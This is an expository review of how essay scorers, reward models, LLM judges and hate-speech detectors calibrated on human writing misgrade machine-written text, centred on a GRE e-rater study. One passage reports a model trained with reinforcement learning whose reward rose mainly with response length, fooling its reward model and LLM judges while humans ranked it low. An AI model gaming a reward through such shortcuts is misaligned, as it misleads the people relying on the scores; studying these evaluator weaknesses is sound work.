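# How judges and reward models trained on human-written text fail on machine-written text

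## How an evaluator is calibrated, and what changes when a machine writes the text

Automatic text evaluation means grading writing with a computer program in place of a human reader. Testing companies use such programs to mark essays, social networks use them to find hateful posts, and researchers use them to compare translation systems. AI developers also use them to train chatbots. A program scores a language model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Here, an evaluator is any program that assigns a score or a preference to a text.

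Developers calibrate an evaluator by collecting texts, asking people to judge them, and adjusting the program until its scores agree with those judgements. This does not guarantee that they will agree on other kinds of text. That limit hardly mattered for essays and social media posts while people wrote all of them. Large language models (LLMs) now write a good share, so evaluators calibrated on human-written text often grade machine-written text.

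### The main kinds of evaluator

The oldest design is the feature-based scorer. Its developers list measurable properties of a text, such as the number of grammatical errors or the average word length, and use regression to find the weights that best match human marks. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, built a modern version for applications to an American master's program in public policy. It keeps the same fitting step but uses an LLM's marks in place of counted properties. The LLM marked each essay from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including grammar, clarity, voice and commitment to public service. Five admissions officers then rated up to 100 essays each, and a fitted model predicted their ratings from the seven marks. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.70.

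A fine-tuned classifier or metric doesn't need a list of features. Developers take a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text, attach a small output layer, and adjust the whole network on texts with human labels. If the output is a category ("hateful" or "not hateful"), the result is a classifier, and if it is a number, the result is usually called a metric. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) tried both designs in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* to predict how long readers' eyes rest on each word. Their feature-based models received 15 properties of a word and its surroundings, such as its length, its frequency and its position in the paragraph, while their neural models received the paragraph itself. A quality metric is built the same way but predicts quality instead of reading time. Anyone can see which properties a feature-based score depends on, but a neural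 model learns what to use during training, without producing a list that people can read.

A reward model is a neural network that learns from comparisons. For a given prompt a person sees two responses and picks the better one, and the network must give the chosen response the higher number. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard recipe comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which assigns each item i a strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

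P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability over all the recorded choices:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If a reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

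The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, even if each prompt gets a different constant. So if every training pair consists of two machine responses, the comparisons don't determine how human text scores relative to machine text. The finished model still scores human answers, but the level of those scores is a by-product of training on machine text.

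An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a general language model instructed to grade a text or choose between two. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which asks for an impartial comparison, a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt also instructs the model not to let the order or length of the answers affect the verdict, which shows that its writers were concerned about these biases. Calibrating an LLM judge means trying out instructions and checking the verdicts against those of people, and many users skip the check. Lambert reports that LLM judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models.

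### Three calibration histories

How an evaluator behaves on new machine text depends more on the texts people used to calibrate it than on its design. People often conflate three calibration histories that lead to different expectations about this behavior.

Some evaluators are calibrated only on human writing. They include essay scorers such as the one used for the GRE (an American graduate admissions test) and most hate-speech classifiers from before ChatGPT. The reading-time model of Cekini and colleagues is another example. They trained it on eye movements over *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedic texts, tested it on more human writing, and then applied it to LLM rewrites of 496 human articles. It predicted that readers would spend longer on each word of the rewrites. That may well be right, but the model was never trained or tested on eye movements over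 machine text.

Other evaluators, including translation metrics and many modern reward models, are built from human ratings of older machine text. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers prompt LLMs for candidate responses and pay annotators to say which is better. *AutoMetrics* (2025) lists one widely used reward model, GRM, as a tool for judging LLM output that its developers tuned on about 80,000 preferences. Human text may be the unfamiliar input for such a model. Its underlying network learned English mostly from people, but the comparisons that taught it to score may have contained no human answers. A reward model that scores a good human essay too low is therefore failing differently from an essay scorer that scores a machine essay too high, even though both favor the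 machine text.

LLM judges are pretrained mostly on human text, then tuned on instructions, responses and preferences, with much of that data written by models. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. A judge therefore has some familiarity with both human and machine text, and may favor the style that its own training reinforced.

An evaluator can also be calibrated on a deliberate mix of human and machine text. Isley and colleagues had each officer rate a set of essays, half probably written by humans and half probably by AI, so their scorer's weights reflect ratings of both kinds of text. Few widely used evaluators are calibrated on both.

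### A simple model of the score

A short equation is enough to describe most of the errors that an evaluator can make on unfamiliar text:

score = b × quality + c × surface features + noise

Quality is how good careful readers would judge the text to be. Surface features are properties such as clean grammar, length or rare words, expressed on the same scale as quality. Calibration sets the weights b and c, and noise is everything else that affects the score. The equation separates quality from surface features, which a single score combines. It is a simplification, because real evaluators are not this linear and neither quality nor surface features is really one number.

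In human writing, quality and surface features tend to rise together, since people who argue well usually spell well too. Suppose every human text had features exactly equal to its quality. An evaluator would then reproduce the human judgements perfectly with b = 1 and c = 0, with b = c = 0.5, or with b = 0 and c = 1, which ignores quality altogether. We could not distinguish these three evaluators using any amount of such text. Real correlations are weaker, so calibration does penalize an evaluator that relies on features alone. But features are easier to detect than quality, so the evaluator still tends to give them some weight. A surface property that is given weight because it correlates with quality, without being quality itself, is a shortcut feature.

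Suppose that calibration has settled on b = c = 0.5, and leave out the noise.

| Text | Quality | Features | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Machine text | 3 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Machine text A | 4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Machine text B | 3.5 | 5 | 4.25 | +0.75 |

The human text's score matches its quality. The machine text in the second row is no better, but its score is one point too high because it has fewer mistakes and longer words. If every machine text's features were two points above its quality, every machine text would score exactly one point too high. This constant error is an offset. It doesn't change the order among machine texts, but it distorts comparisons between machine and human texts and decisions based on a fixed pass mark.

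Suppose instead that all machine texts, including the bad ones, have features of 5. Their score is then 2.5 plus half their quality, so texts of quality 2 and 4 score 3.5 and 4.5, where human texts of the same quality would have scored 2 and 4. The gap has halved, and a moderate amount of noise can now reverse the order. This is compression, in which an evaluator gives nearly the same score to texts that people tell apart. Scales with a ceiling make it worse. The grammar rubric of Isley and colleagues awards full marks to any essay with at most one surface error. That rule is sensible for applicants, but it cannot separate two texts that contain no errors.

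The last two rows show a rank reversal, in which A is the better text but B scores higher. Noise does not cause the reversal, and subtracting a constant from both scores does not fix it. In general, a reversal happens when the worse text's lead in features, times c, exceeds the better text's lead in quality, times b. Here the two products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The closer two texts are in quality, the smaller the lead in features needed to reverse their ranking. This is why an evaluator can look reliable on a mix of good and bad writing but fail when all the writing is decent, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

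### When a different score is an error

A machine-written text may score higher than a human-written one because it is better, and the scores alone cannot rule this out. A difference between their scores counts as an error only if independent human judgement of the same texts disagrees with it.

Testing an evaluator on machine-written text requires human marks for that text, which studies often don't collect. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes a small experiment in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 20 Estonian graduation essays and an LLM grader marked them. Nineteen received the maximum of 27 points, and the other lost a point for spelling. Human graders had given 764 student essays an average of 13.95, about 13 points lower. The same LLM grader gave the student essays an average of 18.2, so a little over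 4 points of that gap come from leniency that has nothing to do with who wrote the essay. The remaining 9 or so could come from better essays, an error specific to machine text, or both, and only human marks for the 20 machine essays could show how much comes from each. The identical top marks are likewise consistent with either score compression or 20 excellent essays.

Human judgments of the same kind of output can show whether an evaluator is wrong. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), one language model was trained with reinforcement learning on scores from a GRM reward model. LLM judges rated it highest among the models trained with reinforcement learning. Human annotators, who ranked responses from seven models to each prompt, consistently placed it low and disliked its verbosity. During training, its reward had risen mainly with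 the length of its responses. Length was therefore a shortcut feature for the reward model, and apparently for the LLM judges too. The comparison included no human writing.

Raters in a test of an evaluator should not know who wrote the text, but they may still guess even if the author's name is hidden. Isley and colleagues asked their admissions officers how likely it was that AI had written each essay. The officers were moderately good at telling. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have suspected the AI essay more about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the measured quality of the writing. Once the analysis accounted for suspicion, whether a commercial detector had flagged an essay as AI-written made no measurable difference to its rating. The program prohibited AI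 use, so the lower ratings may partly reflect disapproval rather than literary judgement, and being asked about authorship may have made the officers warier than usual.

Human graders do not always agree with each other. One of the two Estonian graders gave the top mark seven times and the other gave it twice, never to the same essay. An evaluator whose scores differ from one grader's by a point or two may be doing no worse than a second grader.

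### How machine text differs as a population

Whether the equation produces errors in practice depends on how far machine text departs from the link between features and quality that holds in human writing. The most obvious departure is that machine text has fewer mistakes. In Isley and colleagues' data on 7,462 admissions applications from 2020 to 2025, essays improved sharply after the release of ChatGPT, with large gains in grammar, style and clarity and more modest gains in responsiveness to the question, voice, commitment to public service and leadership. By 2025 a detector flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants. The link between surface and substance had partly weakened in a real applicant pool, as in the example with features of 5 and quality of 3, though less drastically. These results call for some caution because the quality scores themselves come from an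 LLM-based evaluator.

Models have trouble making as many errors as human learners do. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), a model wrote essays with deliberate mistakes, imitating language learners, to provide training data for essay scorers. Its essays still generally had fewer errors for their length than the learners' own. The gap tended to narrow at higher proficiency levels, so the two sets of essays differ most among the weak ones, where error counts matter a lot for scoring.

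Machine text also tends to be less varied, although the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, gave language models the headlines and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraphs. They then used a formal grammar of English to identify the constructions in each sentence. The journalists used a more varied set of constructions than any of the models. In the journalists' paragraphs, 32% of sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with between 1% and 4% for the newer models (GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which are now dated themselves). The grammar could parse about 98% of the newer models' sentences and 95% of the journalists', which is a sign of regularity more than of correctness. The newer models were also less varied than those of 2023. But the older models continued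 a text, while the newer ones followed an instruction to write a paragraph of several sentences, so it is hard to say how much of the change comes from the models themselves.

Findings on vocabulary seem to conflict. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found that all but two of the studies it reviewed report a less diverse vocabulary in machine text. But Cekini and colleagues found that their rewrites used longer, rarer and more diverse words than the originals, and were still easier to predict from context. Part of the explanation may be that a single machine essay can use a wide vocabulary while a thousand of them use the same one. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared a human collection and a machine collection, each containing 8 million words and punctuation marks. In the human collection, 89% of four-word sequences were distinct,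 compared with 69% in the machine collection. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human collection and 2,787 times in the machine collection. The machine texts came from running a number of prompts through various models, so some of the repetition may reflect shared prompts.

That last worry is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models converge on the same few ideas when they answer open-ended requests, and it counted pairs of answers whose similarity exceeded a threshold of 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original work collected no human answers for comparison. They also found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas pass the threshold merely because they answer the same prompt. The original pairs pass it two to three times as often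 as pairs expressing different ideas, so some excess similarity remains after this correction. Reduced variety in grammar and set phrases has been measured against human baselines, but how similar people's ideas would be on the same prompts is still unknown.

The recurring style is better established. A model's stylistic fingerprint is the wording, structure and formatting by which one can recognize its text. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models use more nouns made from verbs ("operation" from "operate"), more participial clauses, and fewer expressions of belief or doubt than human writers do. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested whether instructions can hide the fingerprint. Six models from late 2025, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 2,400 product reviews imitating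 100 real reviewers. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs still picked the right source out of seven (the six models and the humans) 87% of the time, and it recognized more than 95% of the human reviews. Gemini 3 Pro passed for human most often, largely by copying around 700 whole sentences from the reviews it had seen. The list of telltale words includes "don't" twice, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one, so part of the fingerprint may be typography.

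Machine text can have a stylistic fingerprint and still vary in style. In that study, the reviews from four of the six models varied in style about as widely as the human reviews did, but in a different region. Because style varies from model to model and from text to text, the c term also affects comparisons between machine texts and can reverse their ranking. If all machine texts had the same surface feature values, the c term would cancel in these comparisons. The evaluator might still shift and compress the scores, but, noise aside, it would rank the texts correctly.

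## Essay-scoring software on AI-written essays

*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few tests of an evaluator on machine-written text that include expert human marks for the same texts. The evaluator was e-rater, a scoring engine that ETS (the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE) calibrated on human essays. Ten language models each wrote 100 essays on each of two official GRE prompts, for a total of 2,000. One prompt was about whether governments should fund research with unclear consequences, and the other was about whether studying a society means studying its major cities. The researchers added only a request for about 500 words, the typical length of a GRE essay.

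Three of the models were from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 8B) and seven were from 2023. Professional GRE raters scored every essay from 0 to 6 under the usual rubric, without knowing that machines had written any of them. E-rater then scored the same essays.

### What e-rater measures

E-rater scores essays based on a set of features. ETS states on its website that E-rater cannot read and so cannot evaluate essays the way human raters do. Zhong and colleagues reported seven features for the machine essays and for 200 human essays from the 2021 GRE, before ChatGPT existed. The table gives the averages for the human essays, the two best models, and the worst model, which was the original 13-billion-parameter Llama.

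| Feature | What the engine computes | Human | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Errors such as run-on sentences and wrong pronouns | −0.082 | −0.075 | −0.080 | −0.081 |
| Mechanics | Errors in capitals, punctuation and hyphens | −0.103 | −0.050 | −0.048 | −0.036 |
| Usage | Missing or wrong articles, nonstandard verbs | −0.076 | −0.035 | −0.059 | −0.041 |
| Style | Repeated or inappropriate words | −0.333 | −0.328 | −0.317 | −0.344 |
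| Organization | Logarithm of the number of discourse units | 2.114 | 2.457 | 2.344 | 1.830 |
| Development | Logarithm of the units' average length | 4.290 | 3.794 | 3.824 | 4.428 |
| Word complexity | Average word length in letters | 5.111 | 5.895 | 6.100 | 4.648 |

Zero means no errors on the four error features, and higher values are better on the others. A discourse unit is a stretch of text that serves one purpose in the essay, such as stating the thesis or supporting a point.

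None of the seven features depends on whether an argument holds up. "Organization" is the logarithm of the number of units in an essay, and "development" is the logarithm of the number of words per unit. A typical human essay had about 8 units of 73 words each, and a typical GPT-4o essay had about 12 units of 44 words each. The original Llama had the highest development value of any writer in the study, but the raters thought its essays were very bad.

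A fluent but shallow essay can get close to the maximum on the error features, which don't measure the quality of its argument. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mechanics feature in the engine's latest version is minus the square root of the number of errors per word. On that formula, a 500-word essay with five errors gets −0.1, about the human average, and one with a single error gets −0.045. GPT-3.5's essays averaged −0.013, which is possible only if most of them contained no detectable mechanical errors.

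The machine essays had a narrower advantage than later summaries suggest. Hao (2026) writes in *AI-assisted Writing*, an ETS article about the study, that AI essays consistently beat human ones on language-related features. In the 2024 figures, this is true of mechanics and usage for all ten models. But the grammar values are nearly the same for people and machines, and people did better on style than eight of the ten models and wrote longer discourse units than every model except the original Llama. The machine essays gained mainly from clean punctuation and usage, more discourse units and, for eight of the models, longer words.

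Together, the seven features still set the machine essays clearly apart. Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on these features alone to distinguish each model's essays from human ones. It was right 98.8% of the time for GPT-4o, 99.5% for Gemini and 94.8% for the original Llama, which was the hardest to distinguish. So e-rater was applying its weights to combinations of features that were rare among human essays.

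### Offset and rank reversal in the scores

The engine overrated every model:

| Model | Raters' average | e-rater's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | +0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | +0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | +0.68 |
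| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | +0.66 |
| Llama (original) | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

The difference between e-rater's scores and the raters' scores is close to a constant offset. It is between 0.3 and 0.8 points for nine of the ten models, and it averages 0.6. E-rater would therefore have worked fairly well for ranking these models, since it puts them in the same order as the raters except that Gemini and GPT-4o are swapped.

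GPT-4o and Gemini are the only pair that the raters and e-rater ranked in opposite orders, and the evidence for this reversal is weak. The raters scored Gemini 0.11 points higher, but the published score distributions imply a standard error of about 0.06 for that gap, so it could be due to chance. E-rater scored GPT-4o 0.24 points higher, more than six times the standard error of that gap, which is a clear advantage that the raters' scores did not show. GPT-4o's essays had more discourse units and fewer usage errors than Gemini's, which could explain the gap in e-rater's scores, but the responsible feature can't be identified without e-rater's weights.

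The engine's most serious failure was on essays by the original Llama, which, unlike the Vicuna and Koala models built from it, had no further training to follow instructions. The raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower. On the GRE rubric, a 2 describes writing that largely ignores the task or has serious weaknesses. The engine gave 78.5% of the essays a 4 or higher, so it must have scored more than half of them at least two points above the raters. Llama's essays did have few mechanical errors and long discourse units, and they were roughly the requested length on average.

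Machine-written essays could fool scoring engines long before LLMs. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program built to show that incoherent essays can earn high marks from several engines if they contain the properties the engines count. ETS researchers later reported a filter that flags that program's essays, but the filter doesn't give the engine a way to judge whether other essays make sense.

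### How much the engine compressed the scores

E-rater gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or a 6, while human raters gave 39% of them a 4 or below. The raters split GPT-4's essays almost evenly between 4 and 5, but e-rater gave 98% of them a 5, losing almost all of the distinction the raters had made. E-rater's scores also varied less than the raters' on Gemini's essays, with a standard deviation of 0.26 compared with 0.55.

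Some of this difference may not come from a flaw in the engine. Human raters are inconsistent, so their scores vary even when essays are equally good. Zhong and colleagues do not report how well two raters agreed on these essays, or how well the raters agreed with the engine on each essay. Whole-number scores can also hide small differences. The essays were probably similar in quality, since each model answered the same prompt 100 times at a fairly low randomness setting, and the essays by GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini were especially close to one another in meaning.

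Compression also narrows the gaps between models. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B was 0.36 points in the raters' scores and 0.05 in the engine's. The engine didn't compress scores for the original Llama, which varied slightly more than the raters' did, but around an average of 4 instead of the raters' 2.

### What the comparison lacks

Zhong and colleagues used the 200 human essays from 2021 to compare features and train detectors, but they do not report scores for them. They cite earlier work showing that e-rater agrees well with raters on human writing, but they do not show that it did so on these two prompts. If e-rater also scored the 2021 essays 0.6 points too high, the offset is not specific to AI-written essays. That seems unlikely, since e-rater's average is close to the raters' for most groups of human test-takers, but the scores for the 2021 essays would have settled the question.

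E-rater, the ETS scoring engine, also disagrees with human raters on essays by some groups of human writers. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, studied notable gaps between the two for some demographic groups on the GRE. On TOEFL, the ETS test of English for foreign students, e-rater tended to inflate the scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to The Hechinger Report, which suggests that some may have memorized well-structured paragraphs that human raters recognized as off-topic. If so, e-rater rewarded polished prose that did not answer the question, and essays by language models now benefit from the same weakness without any deliberate attempt to exploit it. ETS limits the effect of such errors by using e-rater alone only for practice tests and combining its scores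 with human scores in real exams.

Raters who read many similar essays on the same prompt might also give lower marks because they tire of them or, like the admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues, suspect that AI wrote them. But this could hardly explain why the raters and the engine disagreed much more about the original Llama, whose essays were the least alike of any model's.

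The averages above come from the 2024 version of the study. In October 2025 Zhong and colleagues issued a revision titled *AI-generated Essays*, and in its abstract they call for new features "to capture deeper thinking" and for recalibrated weights. A journal has since published the work, and Hao, summarizing that article, repeats the main finding that e-rater scored AI essays higher than human raters did.

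All ten models are old, and the size of the offset will not carry over to newer ones. The scale stops at 6, so e-rater has less room to overrate essays as they improve, and it could not overrate an essay that deserved a 6. The compression would remain, because e-rater already gives nearly every essay a 5 or a 6 and has little room to score better ones higher.

### Neural scorers trained on student essays

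E-rater scores an essay from about seven numbers, whereas a neural scorer processes the words themselves. Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues tested whether that helps in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023). They trained seven scorers on 15,437 human essays, most by American pupils in grades 7 to 10 and the rest by people taking a Cambridge English exam. They then applied the scorers to 3,023 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written on the same prompts.

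Three of the scorers were feature-based, using word categories and measures such as sentence length. Two were older neural networks that look up each word in a fixed table of vectors. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained transformer networks that the researchers fine-tuned on the student essays. The researchers did not train any of the scorers on GPT essays.

The researchers reported that the two transformers scored GPT-3.5's essays 10–15% higher than the human essays. BERT, for example, gave GPT-3.5's essays an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the human essays 0.68. The other scorers gave human essays the higher scores, by 10–15% for the feature-based scorers and 26–32% for the older neural networks. The pattern was the same for GPT-4's essays, but their advantage with the transformers was smaller.

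Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that no human graded the GPT essays, and add that people's attitudes to automation could bias such grades. The automated scorers disagree about the same essays, so they can't all be right, but without human grades the experiment doesn't show which are wrong.

Other figures in the study give reasons to distrust the older scorers more. On the Cambridge essays, scores from the two older neural networks correlated with human marks at only 0.13 and 0.12, and those from the feature-based scorers at between 0.17 and 0.32, compared with 0.52 for BERT and RoBERTa. All seven scorers did much better on the American essays, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.77. The older scorers marked GPT text down most in arguments, letters, comments and suggestions. The last three genres occur only in the Cambridge data, where these scorers graded human-written essays poorly.

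The finding that older scorers prefer human writing holds for essays of equal length. GPT essays tended to be longer than human ones, and scorers generally reward length, so the researchers controlled for it when comparing scores. Length was by far the strongest predictor in their model. Before any adjustment, the scorers typically gave the GPT essays on the American prompts higher marks than experts had given the pupils. A school that ran the older scorers on raw submissions might therefore find that they favor GPT essays.

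Those unadjusted scores for GPT text also varied less than the experts' scores for pupils. This may be because the comparison sets a program's predictions against human marks, and not because the program compresses its scores for GPT text in particular. A scorer fitted by regression produces a narrower range than the marks it learned from, even on the kind of human essays it was built for, because it moves uncertain cases toward the average. A fair test would compare the scorer's range on GPT essays with its range on human essays, and then compare each with the range of human marks for the same essays.

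### Why transformers might favor GPT text

Bevilacqua and colleagues offer three explanations for the transformers' higher scores on GPT text. Older scorers depend on fixed word lists or vocabularies, while transformers split unfamiliar words into known pieces and so cope better with new text. BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models also learned from overlapping sources, including Wikipedia, books and web pages, which may make GPT's prose familiar to the scorers. Finally, the transformers are more accurate on human essays, so they may be better at recognizing good writing by anyone, in which case their higher scores for GPT text would be correct.

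To investigate familiarity, the researchers looked at BERT's attention weights, which control how much a transformer draws on each word when it processes the others. BERT gave some weight to words that appeared in the GPT essays but not in the student essays used for fine-tuning. Many were names, such as "bronte" and "helen", and others were literary terms, such as "antagonists" and "characterizations". Any information BERT had about these words must have come from training before fine-tuning, which fits the idea of overlapping sources.

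But this does not show that familiarity raised the scores, because a word can receive attention and still lower a score or leave it unchanged. Literary terms may also be a fair sign of a better essay about literature. And for the words whose frequency differed most between human and GPT text, BERT's attention was mostly higher in the human essays. A more direct test would have been to replace the suspicious words with plain equivalents and score the essays again.

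Human graders could also have checked the essays' content, which none of the seven scorers could do. GPT-4 declined to answer two of the 68 prompts because it could not identify the book in question, but GPT-3.5 wrote essays for both. If GPT-3.5 had made up the plot, a human reader might have noticed.

The human essays came from pupils aged 12 to 16 and language learners, so GPT-3.5 quite plausibly wrote better essays than most of them. In the GRE study, which used a harder task, raters gave GPT-3.5 an average of 4.42 out of 6. BERT may therefore have been right to score GPT-3.5's essays higher, though the size of the difference may have been wrong.

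### LLM graders show similar weaknesses on human work

Since 2023 many researchers have replaced fine-tuned scorers with LLM judges. These judges can also compress scores, including on human writing. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which machine marks clustered in the middle of the scale. On undergraduate psychology essays, LLMs marked weak work more leniently than instructors did, and strong work more harshly. Compressed scores on machine-written essays are therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to machine text unless the same grader separates human essays properly.

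LLM graders also appear to give weight to surface features of essays. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) took student answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing and changed only their surface, adding grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. The data set had only 180 responses. Two LLM graders lowered the essay marks for all three kinds of change, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, despite instructions not to. The mathematics and programming marks hardly changed.

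Many essay rubrics legitimately include grammar, so some of that penalty may be deserved. But a grader that takes marks off for clumsy phrasing will favor text without any, regardless of how good its argument is. In the equation from the previous section, c is above zero for these graders. Jadhav did not test machine-written essays, so the experiment does not show how large this advantage is.

### Training scorers on GPT-written essays

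If calibration on human text alone causes the trouble, adding machine text to the training data is an obvious remedy. Zhang and colleagues, also mostly at ETS, did this, but their purpose was to get more training examples for rare scores and small groups of students.

They used seven writing prompts from a public collection of American school essays. For each prompt and each score from 1 to 6, they gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o a description of essays at that level and five student examples, and had it write new ones. They obtained roughly 120 usable essays per level from GPT-4 and 275 from GPT-4o. Then they fine-tuned small transformer scorers, some on student essays alone and some on a mixture of student and AI-written essays, and tested them on held-out student essays.

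They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two human raters of these essays reach about 0.75. The averages over the seven prompts, calculated from the published results, are as follows:

| Training data | Kappa on student essays |
|---|---|
| 20% of the student essays | 0.77 |
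| 20% of the student essays plus GPT-4 essays | 0.76 |
| 20% of the student essays plus GPT-4o essays | 0.75 |
| All the student essays | 0.82 |
| All the student essays plus GPT-4 essays | 0.82 |
| All the student essays plus GPT-4o essays | 0.79 |

Adding synthetic essays to the training data did little harm. Scorers trained on a fifth of the student essays and all of GPT-4o's essays graded students almost as well as before, even though about 85% of their training data was machine-written. The worst case was a prompt about a cowboy who joined a seagoing relief program, where adding GPT-4o's essays to all the student essays lowered kappa from 0.77 to 0.61.

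Adding up to 1,600 GPT essays to a training set containing a fifth of the student essays did not raise average kappa, whereas using all the student essays raised it by 0.05. The GPT essays did make scoring fairer to small groups. Scorers trained only on student essays tended to overrate Asian and Pacific Islander students, and training on both kinds of essay reduced this. These estimates are rough because the test data included only 15 to 43 such students per prompt.

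The scorers performed very differently on machine text. Zhang and colleagues tested them on GPT essays held out of training and compared each score with the level at which the model had been told to write. Scorers trained only on the full set of student essays reached an average kappa of 0.54 on GPT-4's essays and 0.73 on GPT-4o's. When their training data included essays from the same generator, they reached 0.93 and 0.95.

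The large apparent success of mixed calibration was measured against the intended level of each essay, and no person graded the essays. If a model tries to write an essay worth a 2 and produces one worth a 4, a scorer that gives it a 4 is correct, but its kappa falls. Mixed training also used the intended levels as labels, so the scorer may have learned how GPT-4 writes when told to write badly, which may not be what a human rater would call a 2. Zhang and colleagues make much the same point and recommend that writing experts grade some of the essays. The test sets were also small, with 32 to 49 essays per prompt.

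The experiment shows that two populations of text can have similar surface features without being interchangeable. The GPT essays imitated schoolchildren's writing, including the mistakes, and their e-rater features were much like those of the students' essays. GPT-4's essays had slightly more errors than the students' did. Yet a scorer whose results matched human marks well on student essays often missed the intended levels of the GPT essays. Adding GPT essays to its training data greatly changed its results on GPT text and had little effect on its results on student text.

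One student essay from the same work suggests that a neural scorer can have shortcut features too. The human rater gave this essay on driverless cars a 1 because it had no coherent argument, but a scorer trained only on student essays gave it a 3. An analysis of which words mattered most to the prediction picked out "driverless" and "car", which are both in the assignment. The analysis shows only that changing those words would change the score, not whether the score would rise or fall, so it is just a clue to the cause.

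### What ETS now advises

In the June 2026 article, Hao, a research director at ETS and one of the GRE study's authors, recommends two changes to automated scoring. The first is to check for AI-written text where the rules forbid it, just as systems already check for off-topic, repetitive or memorized essays before scoring. The second is to put less weight on surface language and more on evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis. Hao considers the problem most pressing for unsupervised assignments, since supervision can prevent test-takers from using AI tools.

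Screening looks feasible for unedited AI essays. In the GRE study, detectors trained on one model's essays often recognized essays by other models. But Zhong and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when people revise the generated text or mix it with their own, as many students do. Hao adds that detectors will need updating as new models appear. Screening also doesn't help score essays for assignments that permit AI.

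Reducing the weight on mechanics would shrink the bonus for clean text, but it would not help e-rater rank two clean essays by the quality of their arguments, because none of the seven features in the GRE study measures that. It could also make the engine less accurate on human essays, where punctuation helps predict the mark. Hao maintains that the findings do not mean e-rater is flawed, only that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is a fair defense of e-rater as a grader of unaided human writing. To grade machine writing, it would need features that measure reasoning, as well as human marks on machine-written essays to calibrate those features.

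## Hate-speech detectors on model-written posts

Most hate-speech detectors are also trained on human writing, usually labeled tweets or forum comments, but in the main test of them they did better on machine-written posts than on human ones. A detector gives each post a score and flags it as hateful if the score passes a threshold.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, explain how a detector trained on human posts could fail on model-written ones. On an internet forum, toxic posts may contain more grammatical errors than civil ones, and a classifier may learn to treat errors as a sign of toxicity. It would then miss toxic text that a language model wrote grammatically.

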